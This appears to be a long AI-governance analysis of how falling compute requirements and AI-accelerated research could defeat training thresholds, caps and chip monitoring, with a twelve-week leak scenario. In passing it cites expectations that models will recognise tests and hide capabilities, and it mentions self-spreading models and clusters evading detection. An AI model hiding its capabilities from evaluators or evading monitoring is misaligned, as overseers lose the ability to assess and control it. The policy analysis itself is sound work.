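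Eth and Davidson point out that better algorithms can shorten training runs. But a lab that uses an efficiency gain to shorten a run gives up some of the improvement that was supposed to make the next generation of automated researchers better. With a tenfold gain, it could train an equally capable model in three days instead of 29, or train for the full 29 days and get a model that is better by the equivalent of ten times the compute. It could also split the gain and train for nine days to get a model that is better by the equivalent of about three times the compute.

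Training time is therefore a good argument against the most explosive takeoffs, but a weaker one against a fast first tenfold fall in compute requirements. The lab's existing AI researchers can keep looking for better algorithms while the next model trains. If they are good enough to make research ten times faster, the compute requirement could fall tenfold in five weeks without a new generation of models. Developers can also add a good deal of capability through reinforcement learning, which doesn't require a new pretraining run.

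### Gains that appear only at scale

Josephson attributes perhaps 99% of the historical gain in efficiency to improvements that help mainly in large training runs, and nearly all of that to the Transformer and some of its derivatives. AI researchers with small experiment budgets might overlook the next such improvement.

Josephson gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces the memory a language model needs. When it first appeared in 2019, researchers tested it mainly on small models, where memory was not a major concern and the benefits were not obvious. It became important as models grew. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, also relied mostly on improvements that work best at scale. Its final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. DeepSeek had become famous for using little compute, but it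 still needed a large cluster to benefit from its best ideas.

Davidson objects that researchers can extrapolate from smaller experiments, and that progress hasn't slowed even though few companies can afford frontier-scale runs. Josephson grants part of this, but replies that a "small" experiment at a leading lab may now use dozens or hundreds of H100s. Such experiments probably give enough signal to identify ideas that will work at scale. On that view, scale dependence wouldn't stop a takeoff inside a company with a very large cluster, but it would make it much harder for a small group to start one.

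Davidson's November 2026 essay describes a different problem, that growing clusters can inflate estimates of r. All its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose mixture-of-experts models need 1.1 times less compute than ordinary ones at 10^20 FLOP, and 4 times less at 10^25. A lab that adopted the method early and then built much bigger clusters would credit it with a fourfold gain. In a takeoff, the lab would have roughly the same chips throughout, so a new method of this kind would bring it only the smaller gain.

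How much this matters depends on how companies measure their progress. Davidson compares two ways of measuring the gain from the 2026 methods of an imagined company that trains its best model with 10^25 FLOP in 2025 and 3 × 10^25 FLOP in 2026.

| Calculation | Compute used with 2026 methods | Compute needed with 2025 methods for the same result | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| The natural one | 3 × 10^25 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP | 3.3× |
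| With compute held at the 2025 level | 10^25 FLOP | 2.5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2.5× |

Davidson suspects that rumours of 10× yearly gains come from the first calculation, while the second is the right one for predicting a takeoff. But if companies make the comparison every few months, as Davidson guesses they do, training runs grow only slightly between measurements. The older methods in the comparison also include every invention up to the last measurement, so the company doesn't count the growing value of old ideas as new progress. This differs greatly from comparing a modern Transformer with the LSTM networks of 2012. Davidson concludes that scale dependence counts against an explosion, but probably only slightly.

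That conclusion is safe only if r is well above 1. Since r depends on the logarithm of the gain, lowering the gain from 3.3× to 2.5× reduces r by about a quarter. An r of 2 would still produce an explosion after falling to 1.5, but an r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9 and produce a fizzle. Tadepalli's estimate is so close to 1 that even a modest correction could change the outcome. Davidson wants AI companies to publish the figures that would show how large the correction is.

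A shortage of data could also slow a takeoff. Most of the recent progress in pretraining may have come from better text, as Patel and Han found at small scale, and AI researchers might run short of new data to improve on. Davidson thinks neither a data shortage nor AI that does well in the lab but badly in the real world would stop an intelligence explosion.

### OpenAI's falling loss

The strongest apparent sign of a takeoff came in November 2026, when Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the pretraining loss of 13 of the company's models, all measured on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's own code. The METR analysis *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. The new rate is 7.1 times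 faster, so loss now falls as much in nine months as it used to in more than five years.

The multiple depends on how one fits the lines, and METR has since given a range of four to ten times, according to the Swedish news report *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026). A steeper line also doesn't by itself show that the compute requirement is falling faster. Loss improves when a developer finds better methods or trains with more compute, but only better methods lower the requirement.

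gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread, offers an explanation that needs no help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years. Then, around March 2026, it finished a model with the internal name Spud, which its president, Greg Brockman, described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this reading, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied the research it had stored up and then caught up on scale in several overlapping steps. The five or six months between Spud and GPT-6.2 Astra would have been long enough, since outsiders estimate that the largest training runs take three or four months. gw doesn't claim that this is definitely what happened, but considers it the explanation that any other has to beat.

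Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, except in the larger GPT-4.5. This fits the possibility that the gains since February should be spread over the two years before it as well. If so, the pace looks much slower. From February 2024 to November 2026, METR's two lines fall by an average of about 0.06 a year, which is less than three times the earlier rate.

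Mowshowitz still thinks the data should make people more confident that progress is accelerating, though he reports that Toby Ord suspects the curve's shape is a measurement artefact. OpenAI admits that its held-out sample is small, and its older models split text into tokens differently from its newer ones, which may affect the comparison. Mowshowitz doubts that this explains the curve but doesn't rule it out.

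Anthropic's loss curve, which Kaplan published on 4 December, gives some support to both sides. Techkoll reports that, in METR's view, Anthropic's loss also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's. METR thinks the speedup may be less clear partly because Anthropic's loss kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. We would expect this pattern if much of OpenAI's acceleration was a recovery from a slow period.

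Broader measures of capability don't show a break at the same point. METR would have expected one, since a model that predicts text better is usually more capable. In a note published on 5 December, three of its researchers hypothesized that models also differ in how well they use long answers with many steps of reasoning. A developer can improve that skill without changing the loss much, so capability may have kept rising while OpenAI's pretraining stalled. If they are right, the break in the loss data reflects a change in the source of OpenAI's progress more than a change in its overall speed.

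OpenAI's Pachocki thinks a burst of breakthroughs in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing, according to Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026).

### Anthropic's speed-up

Anthropic has published more than its competitors about how much AI speeds up their work. Its *When AI builds itself* reports that Anthropic engineers contributed eight times as much code per person in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years, but calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity and not quality. In METR's *Notes*, a series of rough research updates, Thomas Kwa argues that under standard economic assumptions the eightfold figure still implies that individual researchers are more than twice as productive.

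Doubling researchers' productivity doesn't double a company's rate of progress, because experiments still need chips. Benzinga (2026) reported that in August, Anthropic described its research as significantly faster with AI but not yet twice as fast. The company had become less sure of that judgement because its most concrete tests no longer detected further improvements in the models.

One of Anthropic's internal tests shows a much larger gain. Anthropic gives each new model some training code to speed up. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times faster in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. The result shows that AI has become very good at one part of the research, but it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its next model 52 times more cheaply. The code for a frontier run is already heavily tuned, and faster code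 doesn't reduce the number of operations unless the method itself improves.

The most detailed outside examination is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had extensive access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping other developers. METR says that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain what it meant. Because of the redactions, outsiders have to argue mainly from one published graph, which plots the scores of Anthropic's models on the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. In 2026 the scores rose at a rate of about 29 points a year, well above the earlier trend.

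METR rejects the idea that a single jump explains the graph. dprkay (2026) re-plotted it in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a slope 1.63 times the earlier one, also fits the data quite well. If the steeper slope came entirely from faster research, the compute requirement would fall tenfold in a little over seven months instead of a year.

Mythos was probably much larger than earlier models, which would account for a jump. Todd points out in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that Mythos costs about five times as much to use, which suggests it is about five times as large. An unusually big increase in training compute brings future progress forward, but a company can't repeat it every few months. Anthropic had also been behind on the index and may have just caught up. Todd doesn't think the cause was AI making Anthropic's researchers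 three times as fast.

More compute for experiments would speed up research even if AI contributed nothing. Anthropic's spending on compute is growing fourfold a year, which could explain a good part of the acceleration. But that spending includes the chips that serve customers, so we can't tell from it how much the research budget grew. Whether the acceleration came from AI or from added compute matters for a takeoff, because a speed-up that depends on buying four times as many chips every year would end when the stock of chips stopped growing.

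nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread that began in 2024, suggests yet another cause. Progress on the Epoch index roughly doubled in speed in the second half of 2024, when reasoning models arrived, but the change was mostly OpenAI's. Anthropic's own progress roughly doubled only in late 2025. If AI assistance had produced a second doubling on top of the first, the frontier should now be moving four times as fast as it did before 2024, and it isn't. Each company has had one doubling, so Anthropic's may just be the benefit of large-scale reinforcement learning, arriving a year later than at OpenAI.

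The timing of the first doubling supports this. Epoch AI found that progress on three of four capability measures became two to three times faster around the time developers began using much more reinforcement learning and inference compute. AI agents were not yet good enough to have caused the speedup. Progress did not accelerate on the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning tasks on which models get only five attempts and no outside tools.

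AI could have helped somewhat under any of these explanations, and Anthropic's estimate of less than a doubling is compatible with all of them. A developer with better evidence would have reason to keep it secret, as the redactions show.

### Google DeepMind's steady trend

In October 2026 Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate and that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

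Google DeepMind's position has since become less clear. In an interview published on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains, according to The News International. This and the company's earlier statement could both be true if AI now does work that would otherwise have required more people, which keeps progress on trend as improvements get harder to find. In the feedback model, research input would then be growing quickly while r stayed low.

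Data on AI's work inside these companies also suggest that it is some way from running the research alone. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares internal figures from OpenAI and Google with popular extrapolations of the length of task that AI can complete 80% of the time. The task lengths extrapolated from benchmark scores are 33 times longer than OpenAI observed on its own work, and 41 times longer than Google did. The forecast in *AI 2027*, a well-known fast-takeoff scenario, was more than 100 times too high for both companies. Naam adds that the gap widened between June and October.

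AI's performance on messy real tasks is a better guide to a takeoff than its performance on benchmarks, because the feedback model starts only when AI can do nearly all of the research. If people still have to do a tenth of the work and can't do it any faster, research can become at most ten times faster, however quickly AI does the rest. Until AI can take over that remaining share, the twofold column of the first table is a better planning assumption than the tenfold one. In the twofold column, the compute requirement falls tenfold in about six months.

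## Which controls on large clusters would weaken first after a breakthrough, and which would hold?

Rules that set a fixed training compute threshold would fail first, because the first developer to use a better method could train a dangerous model with less compute than the threshold. Searches for undeclared clusters would fail next, as the clusters worth finding became small enough to hide in ordinary buildings. Inspections of known data centres and tracking of new chips would hold longest. These controls would still limit how many copies of a model someone could run and how large a successor they could train, but couldn't stop a particular capability from spreading once the method or the model had leaked.

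### Access and performance

*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two effects of cheaper training. The access effect is that more developers can reach a given level of performance as its cost falls. The performance effect is that the same budget buys a better model, so the developers with the most compute also advance. The paper's model includes cheaper chips as well as better algorithms, but a breakthrough in algorithms alone would produce both effects.

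Suppose a dangerous capability, X, takes 10^26 FLOP to reach with today's methods. The table shows how much compute today's methods would need to match what each of three developers could achieve in a month of training.

| Developer | Today | After a 100× gain in efficiency | After a 10,000× gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading lab, 100,000 H100s | 10^26 FLOP (has X) | 10^28 FLOP (has X) | 10^30 FLOP (has X) |
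| Company, 1,000 H100s | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP (has X) | 10^28 FLOP (has X) |
| Small group, 10 H100s | 10^22 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP (has X) |

The lab stays ahead of the company by a factor of 100 in every column, but by the last column all three developers have X. A government that supervises the largest clusters can therefore expect to keep seeing new capabilities early, however efficient training becomes. To keep X rare, it would have to regulate ever smaller developers, and at some point there are too many to regulate.

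The lab's lead may protect against some dangers but not others. In cybersecurity, a developer with stronger models may be able to find and fix weaknesses before people with weaker models exploit them. This may not work in biology. Pilz and colleagues warn that even a very capable protein model might not find a cure for a toxic agent that someone designed with a somewhat weaker one. In that case the weaker model is about as dangerous whether or not somebody else has a better one, and the risk depends on how many people can get the weaker model (the access effect).

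The leading lab's advantage can also shrink when performance nears a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so extra compute adds almost nothing on that task, and small developers have caught up. If a dangerous skill has a similar ceiling, the leading lab would keep only the advantage of running more copies of its model.

The basic model assumes that each developer's spending stays constant, that everyone learns of better methods at the same time, and that developers can use only the models they train themselves. In practice, the leading labs have widened their lead by raising their spending faster than others and keeping their methods secret. Released or stolen weights, however, let others skip training. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest users of compute can address the most severe risks, "at least for a time",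 except those from specialised models. The protein-structure program AlphaFold took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, so oversight of large clusters would have missed it from the start.

### A draft agreement with caps

One of the most detailed proposals for a cap on training compute comes from Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and want a halt, potentially lasting decades, to the development of AI far more capable than people. The United States and China would lead a coalition to enforce these limits:

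| What the draft limits | Level | Rule above that level |
|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | 10^22 FLOP | Advance report, and approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Training a new model | 10^24 FLOP | Ban |
| Further training of a model that predates the agreement | 10^23 FLOP | Ban |
| Chips in one cluster | 16 H100s or the equivalent | Only in declared facilities, under monitoring |

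The cluster limit helps enforce the limits on training. Scher and colleagues calculate that 16 H100s, running at half their peak 8-bit speed, would take 7.3 days to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore do a little training that requires approval, but would struggle to complete a banned run. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the limit by accident.

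The ban starts at 10^24 FLOP, a low level that between 50 and 100 models had already passed by the middle of 2025. Scher and colleagues chose the figure partly to leave a margin for better algorithms, and the draft also restricts research to preserve that margin. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals. The three others that specify a cap set it at 10^25 or 10^27 FLOP, which leaves less margin.

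### How efficiency defeats a cap

Barnett, who also co-wrote the draft, examines how governments could lose the ability to enforce such an agreement. Better algorithms can defeat a cap in the same two ways they defeat a reporting threshold. A developer could train a dangerous model within the cap on a monitored cluster, and inspectors watching the whole run might have no grounds to stop it until the authorities lowered the cap. Or a developer might become able to train the model on a cluster too small for anyone to monitor, where lowering the cap alone wouldn't help.

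Under the draft's limits, the largest unmonitored cluster, 16 H100s, would need two years to train a capability that requires 10^24 FLOP when the agreement begins. A tenfold gain in efficiency would cut that to 73 days, and a hundredfold gain to about a week. At 10× a year, the planning figure used earlier, the tenfold gain would come within a year of the agreement's start if research continued. Scher and colleagues use a slower figure of 3× a year. Even at that rate, keeping the training time at about two years would mean shrinking the largest unmonitored cluster to five H100s after one year and two after the second.

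Containing a finished model is harder than preventing its creation, because running it takes so few chips. Governments would have to monitor every small cluster that could run the model and find out what each was doing. They could look for forbidden work, such as weapons development or AI research, or check that the chips run only approved models. The draft avoids most of this monitoring by treating existing models as safe enough for people to keep using. It offers no comparably easy way to deal with a dangerous model that already exists.

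It is hard to prove that nobody has kept a copy of a model's weights, starting from training, which spreads the weights over many chips and saves more copies along the way. This difficulty matters most between states that distrust each other. A government dealing with one cooperative lab at home might reasonably accept less proof.

Barnett lists 15 developments that could take away governments' ability to restrain AI and judges how reversible each would be. The table leaves out the political ones, such as public dependence on AI.

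| Almost impossible to reverse | Difficult to reverse | Reversible |
|---|---|---|
| Continued algorithmic progress | Losing track of existing chips | Tampering with chip monitoring |
| New paradigms, and gains from running models for longer | Losing track of new chip production | |
| Development of a catastrophically dangerous model | Advances in training across many sites | |
| Release of such a model | Failure of limits on research | |
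| Release of a model that can spread and survive by itself | | |

Everything in the first column is knowledge or software. Governments can, at least in principle, find, buy back or switch off chips, but they can't make people forget a method. Barnett counts a model as catastrophically dangerous if it could cause a catastrophe itself or substantially help to build another model that could. An AI able to do most AI research would therefore qualify even if it had not yet harmed anyone.

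The ratings are one researcher's judgements, and Barnett admits that nobody can identify the points of no return in advance. The ranking still seems right for a fast takeoff, because a government can spend a year repairing neglected chip records but can't raise the compute requirement once it has fallen.

### Hidden clusters, known clusters and new chips

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of a hardware agreement into three tasks: monitoring the chips in known facilities, keeping new chips from escaping control, and finding hidden clusters. They ask how well each would work as the compute needed for a violation fell.

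Finding hidden clusters would become impractical first. Searchers can find most unconcealed sites with about 10,000 H100s, which draw around 10 megawatts. Below that size, AI data centres increasingly resemble other commercial buildings, and there are many more buildings to check. Deliberately concealed sites might escape notice even with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. The 10,000 figure comes from a single analysis of public information, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

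Monitoring known facilities doesn't depend on how much compute a dangerous model needs, because inspectors account for each chip. If they can't tell what the chips are doing, they can have the power cut. Tracking new chips is similarly robust while few companies make them. Only three firms, for example, produce the fast memory that AI chips need. Diverting a few chips does more harm when a few are enough for a dangerous model, so enforcement gets more expensive, but there is no obvious point at which it would fail.

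That comparison covers only technical feasibility and leaves out consumer graphics cards. It also assumes inspectors and tracking systems that mostly don't exist. Ansari cites an estimate that counters built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If a takeoff lasted weeks, governments would have only the controls they had already built.

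### Twelve weeks after a hundredfold gain

In the following scenario, a lab discovers a method that cuts the compute requirement a hundredfold. It rests on these assumptions:

- Capability X takes 10^26 FLOP with the old methods and 10^24 with the new one, and the saving is the same at every scale.
- The lab has 100,000 H100s. It has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations before, so the American state laws already cover it as a developer.
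- Many other organisations have at least 1,000 H100s. All chips run at 40% of their peak speed.
- Nobody else discovers the method independently.
- The California, New York and Illinois laws are in force, and no legislature changes its law during the twelve weeks.
- Export controls stay as they are, and officials can inspect large data centres that they know about.

A hundredfold gain from one discovery would be extraordinary. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer gave a 7.2× gain, though the experiments described earlier suggest a far larger one in large training runs. A series of smaller discoveries could have the same effect. If AI sped up research so that efficiency improved at ten times the planning rate, the compute requirement would fall a hundredfold in about ten weeks.

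| Weeks | Method and weights stay inside | Method and weights leak at the end of week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | The lab trains a model with 10^24 FLOP, and tests show that it has X | The same |
| 3–6 | The lab trains a much larger model with slightly more than 10^26 FLOP | The lab does the same, but from week 5 anyone with a suitable server can run the smaller model |
| 7–10 | The lab uses the larger model for its own research | Organisations with 1,000 H100s train their own models with X |
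| 11–12 | The lab trains a successor with a still better method | The newcomers run their models and start to improve them |

The model from week 1 would take only seven hours to train on the lab's chips. The larger one would take 29 days, and the old methods would have needed almost eight years on the same cluster to match it. A newcomer with 1,000 H100s would also need 29 days to train a model with X, at a cost of about $1.25 million. The table includes two weeks for newcomers to understand the method and prepare.

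Reporting duties would not cover the crucial event in either branch. The first model uses a hundredth of the compute threshold in the state laws and a tenth of the EU threshold. The lab would not have to report it to the states, even if the lab's own tests showed that it was dangerous. The European Commission could designate the model for closer regulation, but only if officials found out about it. The larger model would count as a frontier model in all three states, but the lab would not yet have to publish a transparency report if it kept the model for internal use.

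After the leak, newcomers training at 10^24 FLOP would be far below any threshold. California might not learn of the theft, because it requires developers to report stolen weights only for frontier models, and the stolen model would be too small to qualify.

A training cap at 10^25 FLOP would have prevented X before the breakthrough but would permit it afterwards. The cap would still restrain the lab somewhat, because the larger run would be illegal. But a run just within the cap would match a 10^27 FLOP run using the old methods, which is ten times the compute X used to need. Once the method had leaked, lowering the cap would make the newcomers' runs illegal but would not help anyone find them. A site with 1,000 H100s draws about a megawatt, and Koopmanschap and Barten use estimates of between about 1,300 and 30,000 data centres of at least that size.

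The draft agreement would do better if it were already in force. Inspectors would have to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP and check that it used only permitted techniques, so they would have a good chance of noticing the new method. They would also watch every known cluster of 1,000 chips. But the draft gives countries 120 days to declare and gather their chips, which is longer than the scenario lasts, so a government that adopted it after the leak couldn't expect it to work in time.

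The draft also lets the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the United States and China both approve it. Without that approval, an emergency limit set on the day of the leak would expire early in week 9, before the newcomers had finished training. The draft also would not stop people from running the leaked weights, since a server with eight H100s is within its limit for unmonitored clusters.

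Export controls would work well while the lab kept its secret. A foreign rival would still need 10^26 FLOP to train X, and the American lab would have moved a hundredfold further ahead with the same chips. After the leak, the controls could no longer stop a large country from training X. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an Epoch AI estimate that China has 1.12 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. A thousand chips is less than a thousandth of China's total. China's small share of the world's chips would still limit how many copies of X it could run and how large a successor it could train.

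Officials monitoring large data centres would see the lab's month-long run and could stop it if they had the legal power. They might easily mistake the seven-hour run for a routine experiment. Chip counts and power readings also don't measure the quality of the method, so officials could have perfect records of the lab's compute and still underestimate its model by a factor of 100. In the branch with the leak, they could monitor the lab as well as before but could see few of the newcomers.

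Governments' chance of finding the newcomers depends heavily on the size of the gain. After a tenfold gain, X would still take 10,000 H100s for a month. Searches for undeclared clusters start to become unreliable at roughly that size, so governments would still have some chance.

The effects of a leak also depend on what leaks. If only the method leaked, nobody outside the lab would have X until about week 10, so governments would have six weeks to warn potential victims, strengthen defences and look for suspicious training runs. If only the weights leaked, X would spread immediately, but the people who obtained it would have to discover the method themselves before they could train better models with little compute. A lab that can protect only one of them should probably protect the weights if a single copy of X is dangerous, and the method if the greater danger is the better models others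 could train with it.

### What large clusters would still decide

Compute would matter more than the scenario suggests. By the earlier arithmetic, the lab could run about 300,000 agents and a newcomer with 1,000 chips about 3,000. That hundredfold advantage would matter for further AI research, which also needs chips for experiments, so limits on compute could still slow the search for better methods. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) adds that some innovations take few operations in total but need a lot of hardware at once.

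Compute can also make a finished model more capable. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) describes using large amounts of compute as a reasonably reliable source of improvement across domains, and predicts that regulators will need some broader control over compute as training thresholds weaken. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) warns that a developer could train a model below a threshold and then run it for long enough to match a model above the threshold, at first perhaps on a few important tasks. Many current techniques for doing this stop helping beyond some amount of compute, though labs are working to raise that limit. Gains from extra running time make training thresholds less reliable and large clusters more valuable.

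The owners of large clusters could also use them for defence. In the branch with the leak, the lab would have a much better model than the newcomers from week 7, and far more copies of it, so it could search widely used software for weaknesses before attackers found them. Pilz and colleagues note that companies may not do this unprompted, so governments might have to pay for it. Defenders might also need permission to work inside other organisations' networks, and someone would have to install the fixes. All this would be hard to arrange between weeks 4 and 7 without earlier preparation.

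These arguments make a good case for keeping control of chips after training thresholds have failed. They apply best to dangers that grow with the number of copies and to attacks that a stronger defender can block. They are much weaker for harms that one person could cause with one copy. For such harms, Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling the other things an attacker needs, for example by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

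Control of chips would also have to change, because limiting dangerous uses requires a regulator to know what the chips are doing, while a threshold only requires knowing how much compute went into a model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* acknowledges that this is more intrusive. *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that researchers increasingly see training thresholds as a useful first screen that must be combined with rules on running models. Its ratings cover commercial providers, and it treats models run on people's own hardware as a gap in coverage.

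Cutting the power to known clusters would remain technically possible throughout the twelve weeks, but it would do the most good in the first four, when only the lab had X and the state laws didn't require the lab to tell anyone. After the leak, it would disable the best-equipped defenders and leave most of the newcomers running.

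## Can the rules be made to keep pace?

At today's rate of progress, regulators could only just keep compute thresholds up to date. They need between four months and a year to change a threshold, and the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about tenfold a year, so a new threshold would be two to ten times too high when it took effect. If a takeoff made research ten times faster, no ordinary procedure would be quick enough. Rules that apply to the leading developers as companies, or that slow their research, should last longer. But these rules require auditors inside the companies, and they do little about a small group that already has the more efficient training method.

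### Lowering the threshold

The EU can lower its threshold without passing a new law. Article 51 of the AI Act requires the European Commission to amend the 10^25 figure when necessary, and lists better algorithms and more efficient hardware as possible reasons. The Commission would write the amendment itself, as a delegated act. It would consult experts from the member states and normally publish a draft for four weeks of comment. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, would then have three months to object, and either could extend this by three months. The change would therefore take effect about four to seven months after the draft is published, or sooner if both bodies say early that they won't object.

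California's SB 53 instead requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer every year and recommend changes, starting by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can adopt them. An ordinary bill passed in 2027 would take effect on 1 January 2028. An urgency bill could take effect at once but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

The table shows how far the compute requirement would fall during each procedure, starting from the planning figure of 10× a year.

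| Procedure | Time | Research at today's pace | Research 2× faster | Research 10× faster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act, no extension | 4 months | 2.2× | 4.6× | 2,200× |
| EU delegated act, with extension | 7 months | 3.8× | 15× | Over 100,000× |
| California recommendation and ordinary bill | 12 months | 10× | 100× | Beyond any sensible forecast |

The largest numbers extend the trend much further than anyone can justify, but even the first row shows a serious problem. If research were ten times faster, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP to train when the Commission published its draft would take about 5 × 10^22 FLOP when the new threshold took effect, which fewer than fifty H100s could perform in a month.

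A legislature could avoid the delay by writing a schedule into the law, for example by dividing the threshold by ten every January, but it would have to guess how fast compute requirements will fall. Plausible rates run from 3× to 20× a year, and after three years, thresholds based on those two rates would differ by a factor of about 300. A schedule written in advance also wouldn't account for a takeoff.

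A threshold may not always need to go down. Heim and Koessler agree that better algorithms are a reason to lower it. But regulators would have a reason to raise it if they learned that models just above it pose little risk, and another as cheaper computing brings in developers who can't easily afford to comply. Heim and Koessler recommend adding other measures as training compute becomes a worse guide to risk.

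The lower the threshold, the stronger the case for raising it, because a low threshold covers old and weak models along with dangerous new ones.

| Threshold | H100s needed for a month | Chip rental | A model it would cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | 10,000 | $12.5 million | GPT-4 (2023) |
| 10^24 FLOP | 1,000 | $1.25 million | DeepSeek-R1 (2025) |
| 10^23 FLOP | 100 | $125,000 | GPT-3 (2020) |
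| 10^22 FLOP | 10 | $12,500 | INTELLECT-1 (2024) |

Nobody now regards GPT-3 as dangerous. A university that trained a similar model with 2020 methods would still have to report it under a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, as would a developer that used the same amount of compute with a method a thousand times more efficient.

Effective compute would separate the two:

effective compute = FLOP × efficiency of the method, relative to a reference year

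A run of 10^23 FLOP with the better method would count as 10^26, and the university's run would still count as 10^23. The multiplier would be hard for a regulator to find, because the developer learns it first and may have good commercial reasons to keep it secret. For improvements that depend on scale, the multiplier also changes with the size of the run. The regulator would need to see the developer's own scaling experiments, which is a much bigger demand than asking for a FLOP count.

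### Testing what the model can do

Under a capability trigger, duties begin when a model reaches a set score on a test, however little compute went into it. The score doesn't need to be lowered as algorithms improve, because the danger comes from the capability itself. Universities whose models score below it would have no duties under the trigger.

Lifland and colleagues suggest an overall measure such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, preferably with some private benchmarks so that developers can't tune their models to the questions. Outside evaluators would also test internal models. The EU already has a version of this. When deciding whether to designate a model below 10^25 FLOP, the Commission can consider benchmark results, the number of users and model size, among other things. An independent scientific panel can also alert it to a model that deserves attention.

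The panel can only raise an alert about models it knows about, which is a serious weakness in a takeoff. In the scenario described earlier, the lab trained the first dangerous model in seven hours and kept it inside the company. A capability rule would catch that model only if it required the lab to test every strong internal model before use and report the results to the regulator. Regulators would still need some measure available before training to decide which labs this duty covered, which is why Heim and Koessler prefer to combine capability tests with compute rather than replace compute.

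Tests may also become less reliable as models improve. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki expects that the next models will recognise tests more often and that today's main ways of auditing their alignment will work less well. A low score could then mean either that the model lacks a skill or that it is hiding it.

AI companies set their own capability thresholds, and Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects a lab to rewrite one if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless. The August 2026 version of Anthropic's threshold for novel biological weapons, for example, considers only whether a model can substitute for scarce human expertise. Mowshowitz finds this reasonable as the main concern but worries about relying on it exclusively. A threshold in law would be harder for a company to rewrite, but also harder for a regulator to correct if the test turned out to be bad.

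### Regulating the developer

A law can also apply to a company because of its size and cover everything the company builds. Dean Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for this approach in 2025, suggesting that a measure such as yearly spending on AI research and development could determine which companies are covered. The existing state laws follow this approach only partly, because a company must first cross the 10^26 threshold in at least one training run.

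A spending trigger would be much less sensitive to better algorithms. At the rental price used earlier, 100,000 H100s cost about $1.6 billion a year, and 1,000 cost about $16 million. Suppose the law covered any developer that spent more than $500 million a year on compute. If a new method cut the compute requirement a hundredfold, the law would still cover the large lab, because a lab in a race would use the freed compute for more experiments and better models. The law could require the lab to report the seven-hour model without being amended.

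The thousand-chip developer would fall far below the trigger and be exempt. That is acceptable while only large companies can build dangerous models, but it becomes a serious gap once the method has leaked. Lowering the trigger to $10 million would cover developers of that size, but also many companies that rent chips for ordinary work. A developer trigger is therefore useful for detecting the start of a takeoff but much less useful for tracking its spread.

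This approach also depends on how the law defines a company. A lab could move a project to a subsidiary or a partner, so the law would have to count affiliated firms together and include rented chips as well as owned ones.

### Limits on pretraining loss

Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposed using pretraining loss to compare developers and to inform shared safety standards. Log-perplexity, the form of loss that OpenAI published, is

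log-perplexity = −(1/n) × Σ ln p_i

where p_i is the probability that the model gave to the i-th token of an unseen text, and n is the number of tokens. Perplexity itself is e raised to that number. GPT-4o's 0.904 is a perplexity of about 2.5, so on average the model was as uncertain as someone choosing among two and a half equally likely tokens.

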